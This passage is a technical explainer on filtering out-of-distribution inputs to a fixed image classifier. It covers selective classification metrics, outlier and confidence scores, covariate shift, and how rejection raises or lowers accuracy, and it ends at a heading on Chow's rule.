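# Filtering out-of-distribution inputs to improve a fixed classifier's accuracy on shifted data

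## What it means to filter the inputs of a fixed classifier

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. It usually does well on new pictures from the same source as those examples (in-distribution data) and worse on pictures that differ from them, perhaps because the lens was out of focus or the scans came from another hospital. One response is to add an input filter, which leaves the classifier unchanged but measures how much each input differs from the training data and withholds the prediction when the difference is too large.

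In *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025) tested an off-the-shelf network trained on MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.99 on the original test images and 0.76 on images that the researchers had blurred, inverted, flipped, stretched or covered with noise. They then used a separate model to score every image for its resemblance to the training set, and discarded those that scored below 0.05. Without any change to the network, its F1 score on the remaining altered images rose to 0.90.

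That figure doesn't show how many images passed the filter. Even a stricter cut-off of 0.1 kept 93.7% of the training images, but altered images scored far lower on average (0.075, against 0.441 for the unaltered test images), so any such cut-off rejects a much larger share of them. Accuracy improves because some inputs go unanswered, and most of the terms below are used to report both effects together.

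### The parts of a filter

A classifier that may decline to answer goes by the general name of selective classifier. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, describe such a system as a classifier, a score and a rejection threshold. A working system also needs a fallback for the inputs it rejects, which for Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, is a person or a slower model. If f is the classifier, s the outlier score and t the threshold, the whole rule is:

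answer f(x) if s(x) ≤ t; otherwise send x to the fallback

Here a higher score means a less familiar input. Many papers, including the one by Schreyer and colleagues, give familiar inputs higher scores instead, and reversing the inequality then gives the same filter. Accuracy is the same whether the filter blocks an input before classification or discards the prediction afterwards.

Because the classifier is fixed, the filter cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy on the remaining inputs rises only if the filter removes misclassified inputs at a higher rate than correctly classified ones.

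### Covariate shift and new-class shift

A blurred 7 is still a 7. Under covariate shift the inputs change while the set of classes and the correct labels stay as they were. *Certify or Refuse* (2026), a paper on risk control for selective classifiers, builds on the formal version of this condition. Writing P for the old data and P′ for the new, it amounts to:

P′(y | x) = P(y | x), while P′(x) ≠ P(x)

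The mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label y for a given input x stays the same. This condition is easy to break by accident. For example, a digit 5 flipped vertically looks like a 2, so its original label is no longer correct. Schreyer and colleagues removed such "imposters" from their analysis.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, count several everyday changes as covariate shift: image corruption, a different scanner or clinical site, satellite pictures from another season, a breed of animal absent from the training set. They contrast these with new-class shift, in which the true class is not on the classifier's list at all. Their example is a classifier for apes and bears that receives a meerkat, or a photograph of a house number. (Other authors write "semantic shift" or "label shift" for the same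 thing.)

The distinction determines whether rejecting a shifted input can discard a correct answer. The ape-and-bear classifier must call the meerkat an ape or a bear, so rejecting that picture loses no correct answer. A blurred ape does have a correct label, which the classifier may well predict, so a filter that rejects the picture for its blur may discard a correct answer. Among shifted inputs, then, filtering puts correct answers at risk only under covariate shift. Under either kind of shift, the filter can also reject in-distribution inputs that the classifier would label correctly, because no real score separates in-distribution inputs perfectly from the rest.

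In a traffic-sign experiment in *Generatively Augmented Neural Network Watchdog for Image Classification Networks* (2021), the classifier's accuracy fell to about 33% when two thirds of the images came from outside its domain. The classifier could not get those images right, so a perfect filter would pass only the remaining third and lose no correct answers. By contrast, the unfiltered F1 of 0.76 on the altered digits means that the network still read most of them correctly, so a filter that caught every altered image would mostly reject correct answers.

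Researchers generally run controlled tests of covariate shift on the corruption benchmarks that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts), each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet photographs. CIFAR-10-C is its counterpart for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. These corruptions are unfamiliar only to a classifier that has not trained on them, and Zimmermann (2025) points out in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web already contain plenty of blur and JPEG artefacts.

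### Coverage, risk and the curve that joins them

Coverage is the share of inputs that pass the filter. Selective risk is the error rate among those inputs, and selective accuracy is one minus the selective risk. For n inputs and a threshold t:

coverage(t) = (number of inputs with s(x) ≤ t) / n

selective risk(t) = (number of wrong answers with s(x) ≤ t) / (number of inputs with s(x) ≤ t)

If the filter rejects every input, the second formula divides by zero. Gogulapati leaves the risk undefined in that case, and *Certify or Refuse* sets it to infinity, so neither assigns such a filter a risk of zero.

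Both quantities depend on the data used to compute them. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) defines them over the shifted data that the classifier receives in use. Stringency, by contrast, is the share of in-distribution data that a threshold would reject, and it can be a poor guide to coverage on shifted data, as in the digits example.

Moving the threshold from strict to lax produces the risk-coverage curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) computes this curve by sorting the inputs from lowest score to highest, then finding the error rate among the first one, the first two, and so on up to all n. The example below uses ten invented digit images, four of which the classifier gets wrong.

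| Rank | Image | Outlier score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean 7 | 0.05 | right | 10% | 0/1 = 0% |
| 2 | clean 1 | 0.08 | right | 20% | 0/2 = 0% |
| 3 | clean but sloppy 4 | 0.12 | wrong | 30% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 4 | lightly noisy 0 | 0.20 | right | 40% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 5 | lightly stretched 3 | 0.31 | right | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 6 | blurred 6 | 0.44 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 17% |
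| 7 | blurred 8 | 0.58 | wrong | 70% | 2/7 = 29% |
| 8 | inverted 1 | 0.67 | right | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
| 9 | very noisy 5 | 0.81 | wrong | 90% | 3/9 = 33% |
| 10 | very noisy 9 | 0.93 | wrong | 100% | 4/10 = 40% |

Without a filter, the classifier is right 60% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 passes the first six images, which raises selective accuracy to 83% at 60% coverage. The four rejected images are three errors and one correct answer, the inverted 1. Tightening the threshold to 0.15 passes only three images, one of which is the misread 4, so risk rises from 17% to 33%. The misread 4 is a familiar image, so a filter that rejects unfamiliar images can remove it only by rejecting nearly all the others too.

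The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, condenses the column of risks into one number. In its simplest form it is their average, where Rₖ is the risk among the k lowest-scoring inputs:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

The AURC for the table is 0.222. A score that put all four errors last would reach 0.113, the best possible with this classifier, and a score that ordered the images at random would average 0.4, the overall error rate. Papers often multiply AURC by 1,000. AURC also falls when the classifier itself improves, so a comparison of two scores is fair only if both use the same classifier, as Liang and colleagues insist.

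Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main metric. Two years later Traub and colleagues, including several members of the same group, objected that it gives too much weight to errors the score ranks as safe. The table supports this objection. The misread 4 enters every average from the third row down and contributes 0.143 of the total of 0.222. The very noisy 9 contributes 0.010, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all n inputs at every step, which reduces the ratio to 8 to 1. In their benchmark of 13 scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the ranking on five of six data sets. Most published results still use AURC.

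### Resemblance to the training data and confidence in the answer

The scores in the table could be either outlier scores or confidence scores. An outlier score, in the strict sense, compares the input with the training data. A confidence score measures how strongly the classifier's output favours one class over the others. A filter can use either, but confidence has to be negated so that a higher score means a more suspect input, as it does for an outlier score.

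The best-known confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest class probability that a network outputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using it to detect both wrong predictions and out-of-distribution inputs. They warned against taking the score literally, because their digit classifier gave random noise images an average probability of 91% for the most likely class. The score was still useful for ranking inputs, since a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. This percentage is called the AUROC, and chance level is 50%.

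Many later "out-of-distribution" detectors are also confidence scores. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, include the maximum softmax probability, the entropy of the prediction, the largest raw class score and the "energy" score among them. They argue that all of these measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to assign, not whether the input is out-of-distribution. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier may be fully confident that an aeroplane is a cat. Li and colleagues find a related fault in detectors that measure distance in the classifier's internal features, because training does not push a network to learn features that its own classes do not require. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, also covers methods that try to reconstruct the input and methods that train on synthetic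 outliers.

This criticism is weaker when accuracy is the only goal, because the filter then has to find wrong answers, and foreign inputs are a problem only when the classifier gets them wrong. Jaeger and colleagues draw the same distinction between an "outlier label" and a "failure label", and complain that much of the field tests against outlier labels while claiming to care about failures.

Liang and colleagues compared a published outlier score, ViM, with their own confidence score on a mix of ordinary ImageNet images and images from classes outside ImageNet. ViM was much better at detecting the images from outside classes (AUROC 0.944 against 0.765). But as the threshold tightened, selective risk rose under ViM and fell under the confidence score, because ViM was worse at separating the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones on the ordinary images. This is a single example with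 one classifier, and it tested only new classes, so it doesn't show how the two kinds of score compare on blurred or noisy images.

### Why filter rather than retrain

The obvious alternative to filtering is to retrain the classifier on the new kind of data. Where retraining works, it is probably better, since it can raise accuracy without rejecting inputs, but it is often not possible. Liang and colleagues point to large pretrained models, whose original training data most users cannot obtain and could not afford to retrain on, and to medicine and finance, where privacy rules protect the data. Some users can reach a model only through an interface that returns predictions, with no access to its weights.

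Retraining also usually requires correct labels for the new data, and nobody has supplied them yet when images from a new camera start to arrive. Training for one shift doesn't reliably prepare a classifier for the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which further training on one type of blur did not help with other types. Finally, a regulator may have approved one exact version of a model. Changing its weights could require a new approval, whereas adding a filter leaves the approved classifier unchanged, even if the filter itself needs checking.

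These constraints also limit the choice of score. A confidence score needs only the classifier's output, so a user who has nothing else can still use it. A score that measures how closely an input resembles the training data normally requires that data, or at least a summary of it, which its holder may be unwilling to release. Schreyer and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method, which keeps a compressed record of every training image, so sharing the filter could expose private details of the training data.

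## How inputs are scored for unfamiliarity

Some outlier scores store the features of every training image, while others store only a set of averages. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023) sorts nine common scores into feature-based, density-based, reconstruction-based and logit-based families.

A neural network classifier passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. The list that enters the final layer is usually called the image's features. The final layer uses the features to compute one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In the formulas below, h is the features of an input x, and z₁, z₂ and so on are its logits.

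### Distance to training examples and to class means

The most direct outlier score is the distance from an input to the training examples that resemble it most. In the version that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, the filter divides every feature vector by its length and then measures the distance to the k-th closest training example, g₍ₖ₎:

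s(x) = ‖ h/‖h‖ − g₍ₖ₎ ‖

Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, describe such a distance as an indirect estimate of density, since a large value means few training examples lie nearby. Dividing feature vectors by their length matters because in-distribution images tend to have longer vectors than out-of-distribution ones, which can put two in-distribution images far apart. In an ImageNet test at a stringency of 5%, this division cut the share of out-of-distribution images passing the filter by 61 percentage points.

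With a conventionally trained ImageNet classifier and the same stringency, only 11% of texture photographs passed this filter, but 78% of place photographs did. Some of the place photographs may have been correct to pass. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *ViM* that many of the benchmark's place images look just like members of ImageNet's own classes.

Mahalanobis distance replaces the individual examples with one mean per class:

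s(x) = min over classes c of √( (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) )

Here μ_c is the mean feature vector of class c. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the training features vary around their class means in each direction. A deviation counts for less in a direction where the training features vary a lot.

The two scores can disagree completely. Suppose a class has four training points in a two-dimensional feature space, at (−3, −1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 1). The left and right pairs might be sevens written with and without a crossbar. The class mean is (0, 0) and the variance is 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, so the Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) is √(a²/9 + b²). The table compares two test points, with k = 1 and without the division by length.

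| Test point | Distance to nearest training point | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 0) | √(9 + 1) = 3.16 | √(0 + 0) = 0 |
| B = (4, 1) | √(1 + 0) = 1 | √(16/9 + 1) = 1.67 |

A is three times as far from the training data as B by nearest-neighbour distance. But A's Mahalanobis distance is zero, the lowest possible, because A lies on the class mean, while B's is slightly more than the 1.41 of every training point. A Mahalanobis threshold of 1.5 would therefore pass A and reject B, whereas a nearest-neighbour threshold of 2 would reject A and pass B.

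Mahalanobis distance fails on A because it treats each class as a single oval cloud (a Gaussian distribution), but this class consists of two clouds with a gap between them. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on real features, class by class, and rejected the assumption that they are Gaussian. The score can still be useful. Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 97% for separating texture photographs from ImageNet images, though only 86% for plants and animals from outside ImageNet's classes.

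### Density models and reconstruction error

A Gaussian mixture model allows for several clouds. It describes the training features as a weighted sum of M Gaussian distributions, and the score is the negative logarithm of the resulting density:

s(x) = −log( π₁N(h; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_M N(h; μ_M, Σ_M) )

For each Gaussian, the filter stores a weight π, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and computes one Mahalanobis-type distance. In the example, suppose there are two equally weighted round Gaussians of variance 1, centred on (−3, 0) and (3, 0). A then scores 6.3 and B scores 3.5, the same ranking as the nearest-neighbour distance gives. But someone has to choose the number of Gaussians, and with only one, A would look familiar again.

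A density score can also detect a shift without indicating whether it lowers the classifier's accuracy. In *TASTE*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) moved handwritten digits around on an enlarged blank canvas, which left accuracy unchanged, and rotated them, which lowered it. Likelihood-based scores did not distinguish between the two shifts.

Reconstruction scores take another route. An autoencoder is a second network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. If x̂ is the rebuilt image, the score is:

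s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

The filter stores the second network and runs it once per input. The network should rebuild images like those it trained on more accurately than other images. *Neural Image Compression* (2023) links this to the widely observed pattern that error is higher where training data are sparse.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the linear counterpart. It finds the directions along which the training data vary most, keeps the first few, and scores an input by how much of it lies outside them. It can work on features as well as pixels. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on diagnosing skin conditions, fits 64 directions to the features of 1,500 training images and reports the share of an image's variation that they reproduce, usually written:

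R² = 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − μ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt feature vector and μ the training mean. This R² is close to 1 for familiar images, so a filter would reject low values.

In the two-dimensional example, PCA with one direction keeps the horizontal axis. A point's error is then its distance from that axis, which is 1 for B and every training point but 0 for A, so A, in the empty gap, scores as more familiar than the training data. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, prove more generally that a linear model that can rebuild several groups of training data exactly can also rebuild any blend of them. Nonlinear autoencoders can avoid the problem in principle but often don't. One that the researchers trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 had a large error on the digit 8 but a small one on the digit 1.

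### Why blur can lower the reconstruction error

An autoencoder's reconstruction error can be a misleading measure of unfamiliarity under covariate shift. The autoencoder's code is usually too short to hold every detail, so much of the error on a clean photograph comes from fine texture and sharp edges. Blur removes this detail, so a blurred photograph can have a lower error than a clean one. Noise raises the error because it varies independently from pixel to pixel, and a short code can't describe that variation.

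PCA makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose that an image has N pixels, the model keeps D directions and the squared error on the clean image is r². If noise adds an independent disturbance of variance σ² to every pixel, the expected error becomes:

r² + (N − D)σ²

For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, with 64 directions kept and σ = 0.1, the noise adds 720 × 0.01 = 7.2 to r². Blur instead shrinks r², because it multiplies fine detail by a factor close to zero, and the directions that PCA discards from photographs mostly represent fine detail. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on recognising generated images, reports a related pattern in nonlinear autoencoders, which reconstruct plain areas of real photographs with lower error than complex ones.

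Yamaç and colleagues measured how large the effect can be in a variational autoencoder, whose training forces the codes to follow a simple probability distribution. Its reconstruction quality rose from 27.6 decibels on clean photographs to 37.0 under the strongest blur, a nearly ninefold drop in squared error. As a detector of degraded photographs, it reached an AUROC of 0.998 on noise and 0.133 on blur. The blur result is far below chance, which means that the score usually ranked blurred photographs as more familiar than clean ones. A filter that used this score would therefore reject clean photographs first. A plain autoencoder with far fewer parameters rebuilt both clean and blurred photographs almost perfectly, so its error was nearly useless for telling them apart (AUROC 0.568).

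Choi and Chung (2019) already reported this weakness in *Novelty Detection Via Blurring*, and responded by training their own detector with blurred images.

### Combining features with logits, and what the scores cost

A filter can combine several measures, as does SAGE, the score that Schreyer and colleagues used on the altered digits. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines two. The first is the residual r, the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. The second comes from the logits:

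s(x) = α‖r‖ − log( e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_C )

C is the number of classes. The constant α is the average largest logit on training images divided by the average length of their residuals, which puts the two terms on a similar scale. Wang and colleagues derive the score by treating α‖r‖ as the logit of an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The softmax probability of that class ranks inputs in the same order as the formula.

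The residual contains information that the final layer discards. On texture photographs, ViM reached an AUROC of 99%, against 81% for the logit term alone. It did less well on photographs of plants and animals (89%), which had the smallest residuals of the four out-of-distribution datasets in the test. If a shift leaves the features within the main directions, the residual stays small.

The table compares storage and running time for an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features per image. The storage figures follow from the formulas. The times are in milliseconds per image, and the softmax time is close to that of running the classifier alone.

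| Score | Numbers to store | Time, Sun and colleagues | Time, Kozyra and Reinert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | none | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | over 2 billion | 10.3 | 95.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 6 million | 35.8 | 137.7 |
| ViM | about 2 million | not measured | 105.3 |

Running times for the nearest-neighbour method differ about ninefold on the same type of network, so the implementation seems to affect speed at least as much as the formula does. The method can also use less storage. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the training images, an average of 54.3% of foreign images passed, compared with 54.7% when they kept them all, and the extra running time disappeared.

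### Confidence scores and the scale of the logits

Five confidence scores are common alternatives to these outlier scores: the largest softmax probability, the entropy of the probabilities, the largest logit, the energy, and the margin between the top two logits. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes, and energy is the negative of the log-sum term in the ViM formula. Both must be negated to serve as confidence scores.

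Doubling every logit doesn't affect accuracy, because the largest logit is still the largest and every prediction stays the same. But Liang and colleagues show that it can change how softmax scores rank the inputs. The table shows this for two images in a four-class problem, the first with logits (4, 2, 2, 2) and the second with logits (5, 4, 0, 0). In every row, a higher value means more confidence.

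| Confidence score | First image | Second image | First, doubled | Second, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability, max pᵢ | 0.711 | 0.724 | 0.948 | 0.881 |
| Negative entropy, Σ pᵢ log pᵢ | −0.92 | −0.64 | −0.26 | −0.37 |
| Largest logit, max zᵢ | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Negative energy, log Σ e^zᵢ | 4.34 | 5.32 | 8.05 | 10.13 |
| Margin, top logit minus second | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Before the doubling, the largest probability makes the second image the surer of the two. After it, the first image is surer. The reason is that this probability depends on the gaps between the top logit and all the others:

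max pᵢ = 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−gap) over the other classes)

The first image has three rivals at a gap of 2, which contribute 3e⁻² = 0.41. The second has one rival at a gap of 1 and two distant ones, for a total of 0.38. Doubling the gaps reduces these sums to 0.05 and 0.14, reversing their order, because the sum depends more on the closest rival as the gaps grow. The margin doubles for both images, so their order by margin stays the same.

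No scale for the logits is the correct one, and Liang and colleagues prove that as the scale grows, softmax scores come to rank inputs exactly as the margin does. In their artificial problem with four Gaussian classes, multiplying the same classifier's logits by 0.1, 1, 2 or 4 gave different risk-coverage curves, so a researcher could make a softmax score look better or worse by rescaling alone. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend margins, including a "geometric" version that first divides each logit by the length of its class's weight vector.

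Ranking images by their largest logit also gives the same order after rescaling, but it doesn't account for how close the second-largest logit is. In the table, the second image gets the higher score even though its top two classes are nearly tied. Rescaling doesn't change how energy ranks these two images, but it can change the ranking of other pairs.

All five scores can fail when an unfamiliar input produces large logits. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) traced part of this problem to a few units in the last feature layer, which respond far more strongly to some unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. The paper's method caps every feature at the 90th percentile of in-distribution activations. At a stringency of 5%, the cap reduced the share of unfamiliar plant and animal photographs that passed an energy filter from 56% to 20%. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%,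 but using the capped features only for the score and the original features for the prediction avoids this loss.

A confidence score can also be learned from a classifier's normal outputs. Diers and Pigorsch fit an isolation forest to the class probabilities that a classifier gives on held-out data. The forest splits the data at random until each point is isolated, and unusual points need fewer splits. The method doesn't need access to features or stored training images.

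### The choice of layer

Evidence conflicts on which layer should supply the features. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) argue for an early layer, reasoning that late layers keep what separates the classes but lose more general properties of the data. They fitted a detector to each layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and found that the same early layer worked best against four foreign data sets. However, the best layer changed with the training data, and their method of finding it requires a sample of foreign images.

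Tests on ImageNet, however, suggest that early layers do little to help detect unfamiliar images. Sun, Guo and Li found that these layers responded similarly to familiar and unfamiliar images. When Wang and colleagues added lower-layer features to the Mahalanobis score, its average AUROC fell from 87% to 56%. Some of the poor results for that score may therefore be due more to the choice of layer than to the formula.

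How well a layer separates familiar from foreign images also depends on the type of corruption. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same corruption to both kinds of image. Gaussian noise weakened the separation most in the late layers, and defocus blur weakened it most in the early ones. The researchers average the scores from several layers because users seldom know in advance which corruption to expect.

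### Scores built for covariate shift

Most of the detection figures above are for images from classes the classifier wasn't trained on. The same scores are much worse at detecting corrupted images of familiar classes. On CIFAR-10-C, Kozyra and Reinert measured an AUROC of 0.63 for energy, 0.62 for nearest neighbours, 0.60 for ViM, 0.59 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.54 for *ReAct*'s capped features. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) also found that scores of this type detect noise, blur and compression only partly. However, letting a lightly corrupted image through doesn't hurt accuracy if the classifier labels it correctly.

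The score that Kozyra and Reinert propose, TASTE, aims to respond only to shifts that affect the classifier. Let f(x) be the probability of the predicted class and p(x) the density of the training data. The score is:

s(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

The gradient ∇f points in the direction in which a small change to the image raises f fastest, and ∇log p points towards more typical images. Δf measures how f curves. Over the training data the expression averages zero, and under a new density q its average is:

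−E_q[ ∇f(x) · ∇log( q(x)/p(x) ) ]

This product is zero when the shift is at right angles to the classifier's sensitivity, however large the shift. In the digit experiment, the score stayed near zero when the digits moved and rose when they rotated. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10-C was no better than that of the simple scores (0.62), although that test does not measure whether a score ignores harmless corruption. The filter also needs a generative model of the training data to estimate ∇log p, and took 122 milliseconds per ImageNet image.

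Yamaç and colleagues instead try to improve reconstruction error as a measure of unfamiliarity. They train an autoencoder on artificially degraded photographs, with a penalty that pulls each rebuilt image towards the clean original and pushes it away from the degraded copy. On blur, the AUROC rose from 0.568 for the plain autoencoder to 0.889. Training included artificial blur but no rain or underwater scenes, so the AUROCs of 0.946 on rain and 0.967 on underwater scenes are better evidence that the method extends to new shifts. These figures measure how well the method detects degraded photographs, not how accurately a classifier labels the ones that pass.

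Lee and colleagues address a mixed case, in which foreign classes arrive while the weather or the camera is also changing. On corrupted ImageNet data, scores that rely on stored training statistics fell to an AUROC of about 0.5 at separating familiar from foreign classes. Their method, DART, stores no training data. It keeps two running averages of features from the incoming stream, one for inputs that seem familiar and one for inputs that seem foreign, and uses the largest softmax probability to sort the first batch. With d₁ as the distance to the familiar average and d₂ as the distance to the foreign one, the score is:

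s(x) = d₁ / (d₁ + d₂)

Both averages move as conditions change, so a change that affects all inputs alike, such as fog, does not necessarily make familiar classes look foreign. DART therefore filters out foreign classes while tolerating covariate shift, and it would not by itself reject a foggy image that the classifier misclassifies. In the main tests, half of every batch came from foreign classes, probably a much larger share than most users would encounter.

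## When discarding inputs raises accuracy

A filter that rejects inputs at random does not change accuracy on the remaining inputs on average, however many it rejects. The gain from any other filter depends on how much more often it rejects inputs the classifier gets wrong than inputs it gets right, and a short identity gives the exact gain.

### The gain as a covariance

Give every input two numbers. The first, "correct", is 1 if the classifier labels the input correctly and 0 if not. The second, "kept", is 1 if the input passes the filter and 0 if not. The mean of "correct" is the overall accuracy, the mean of "kept" is the coverage, and the mean of their product is the share of inputs that are both. So:

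selective accuracy = mean(correct × kept) / coverage

The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Hence mean(correct × kept) equals overall accuracy × coverage + Cov(correct, kept), and dividing by coverage gives the identity:

selective accuracy = overall accuracy + Cov(correct, kept) / coverage

In the earlier table of ten digit images, a threshold of 0.5 kept six images, five of them correctly labelled. The covariance between being kept and being correctly labelled is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.14. Dividing this by the fraction kept, 0.6, gives 0.23, which is the rise in accuracy from 60% to 83%.

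Survey statisticians know this identity as a formula for bias. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, uses it for the gap between the average answer of people who respond to a survey and the average of the whole population, and Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, use it in the same way. A pollster wants the covariance to be zero, whereas someone who filters inputs wants it to be as large as possible. Meng stresses that the identity is pure algebra and needs no assumptions, so it holds for any classifier, score and shift. Meng also rewrites it as a product of three factors, which for a filter are:

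gain = correlation(correct, kept) × √((1 − coverage) / coverage) × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy))

The middle factor is 1 at 50% coverage and 3 at 10%, so a strict filter can produce a large accuracy gain from a weak positive correlation, or a large loss from a weak negative one. The last factor shrinks as the unfiltered classifier approaches perfect accuracy and has fewer errors to remove. Measuring the correlation requires correct labels for the shifted inputs. Without them, a user has to rely on assumptions about the shift even to judge whether the correlation is positive or negative.

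### Gains between sources and within them

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of 1,000 clean inputs and 50% of 1,000 corrupted inputs. A filter keeps 900 of the clean inputs and 200 of the corrupted ones. Within each group, the classifier is as accurate on the inputs the filter keeps as on those it rejects.

| Source | Inputs | Correct | Kept | Kept and correct | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
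|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,000 | 950 | 900 | 855 | 95% | 95% |
| Corrupted | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,450 | 1,100 | 955 | 72.5% | 86.8% |

At 55% coverage, overall accuracy rises by 14 points, although the classifier is no more accurate on clean or corrupted inputs. The gain comes entirely from the change in mix, as corrupted inputs make up half of all inputs but only 18% of those that get an answer. The filter removes more correct answers (495) than errors (405), but accuracy still rises because it removes 74% of all errors and only 34% of all correct answers.

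The covariance splits into two parts that separate this effect from a real ability to find errors. The between-source part is positive when the filter removes more of a source that the classifier handles badly. The within-source part is the average of the covariances inside each source, and it is positive when the filter keeps the easier inputs among those from the same source. For two sources, with q as the share of corrupted inputs, the between-source part is:

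q(1 − q) × (difference in accuracy) × (difference in share kept)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.079. Dividing by the coverage of 0.55 gives 0.143, which is the whole gain because the within-source part is zero.

Suppose the filter still keeps 200 corrupted inputs, but the classifier labels 80% of them correctly. The covariance among the corrupted inputs is then 0.16 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06. Because they make up half of the total, this adds 0.03 to the overall covariance and 5.5 points to accuracy, bringing it to 92.3%. The filter rejects as many inputs from each source as before, but the rejected inputs now consist of 465 errors and 435 correct answers.

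The difference between the two filters depends heavily on the proportion of inputs that are corrupted. The next table varies only this proportion and keeps each filter's behaviour fixed.

| Corrupted share of inputs | Accuracy without a filter | Coverage | Accuracy, blind filter | Accuracy, filter that keeps easier corrupted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 90% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 83% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
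| 50% | 72.5% | 55% | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| 90% | 54.5% | 27% | 65.0% | 85.0% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 20% | 50.0% | 80.0% |

The last row could describe a hospital that has replaced its only scanner. Every input now comes from the new source, so the between-source part is zero, and the blind filter rejects 80% of the inputs for no gain. A test on an even mix of clean and corrupted images would not have revealed this unless the researchers also reported accuracy on the corrupted images alone.

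Analysts have some choice in what counts as a source. If they split the corrupted inputs into lightly and heavily blurred ones, some of the within-source part becomes between-source. An outlier score that tracks blur severity can therefore separate easier corrupted inputs from harder ones without any information about the classifier.

Some evidence suggests that shifted data contain an easier subset for a filter to find. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) scored images by how much an ensemble of trained models disagreed about them. On CIFAR-10 and its shifted versions, the images with the most disagreement contributed most to the drop in accuracy. However, this measure needs several classifiers and isn't an outlier score.

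The within-source part can also be negative. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, filtered predictions by confidence on five data sets in which a misleading cue, such as the background of a bird photograph, usually goes with one label. Average accuracy rose on all five as coverage fell. In one of them, a collection of portraits called CelebA, the task was to predict hair colour, and the misleading cue was gender. Accuracy there fell on the group the classifier already handled worst. Within that group, the more confident predictions were more likely to be wrong.

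Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which they define as a prediction's confidence, with a negative sign if the prediction is wrong. (This differs from the gap between the top two logits.) A confidence filter removes the predictions with margins nearest zero. Suppose a group's margins are normally distributed with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. Without a filter, accuracy is 31%. Rejecting every prediction with a confidence below 1 leaves 6.7% of the group as correct predictions and 30.9% as errors, so accuracy falls to 18%. Most of the group's margins are negative, so removing those near zero discards a larger share of the correct predictions than of the errors.

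The experiment shows that average accuracy can rise while it falls for the people or places on which the classifier is least accurate. It doesn't show how often an outlier filter has the same effect, because these groups were part of the ordinary test data and the scores were confidence scores.

### Chow's rule and the cost of a rejection

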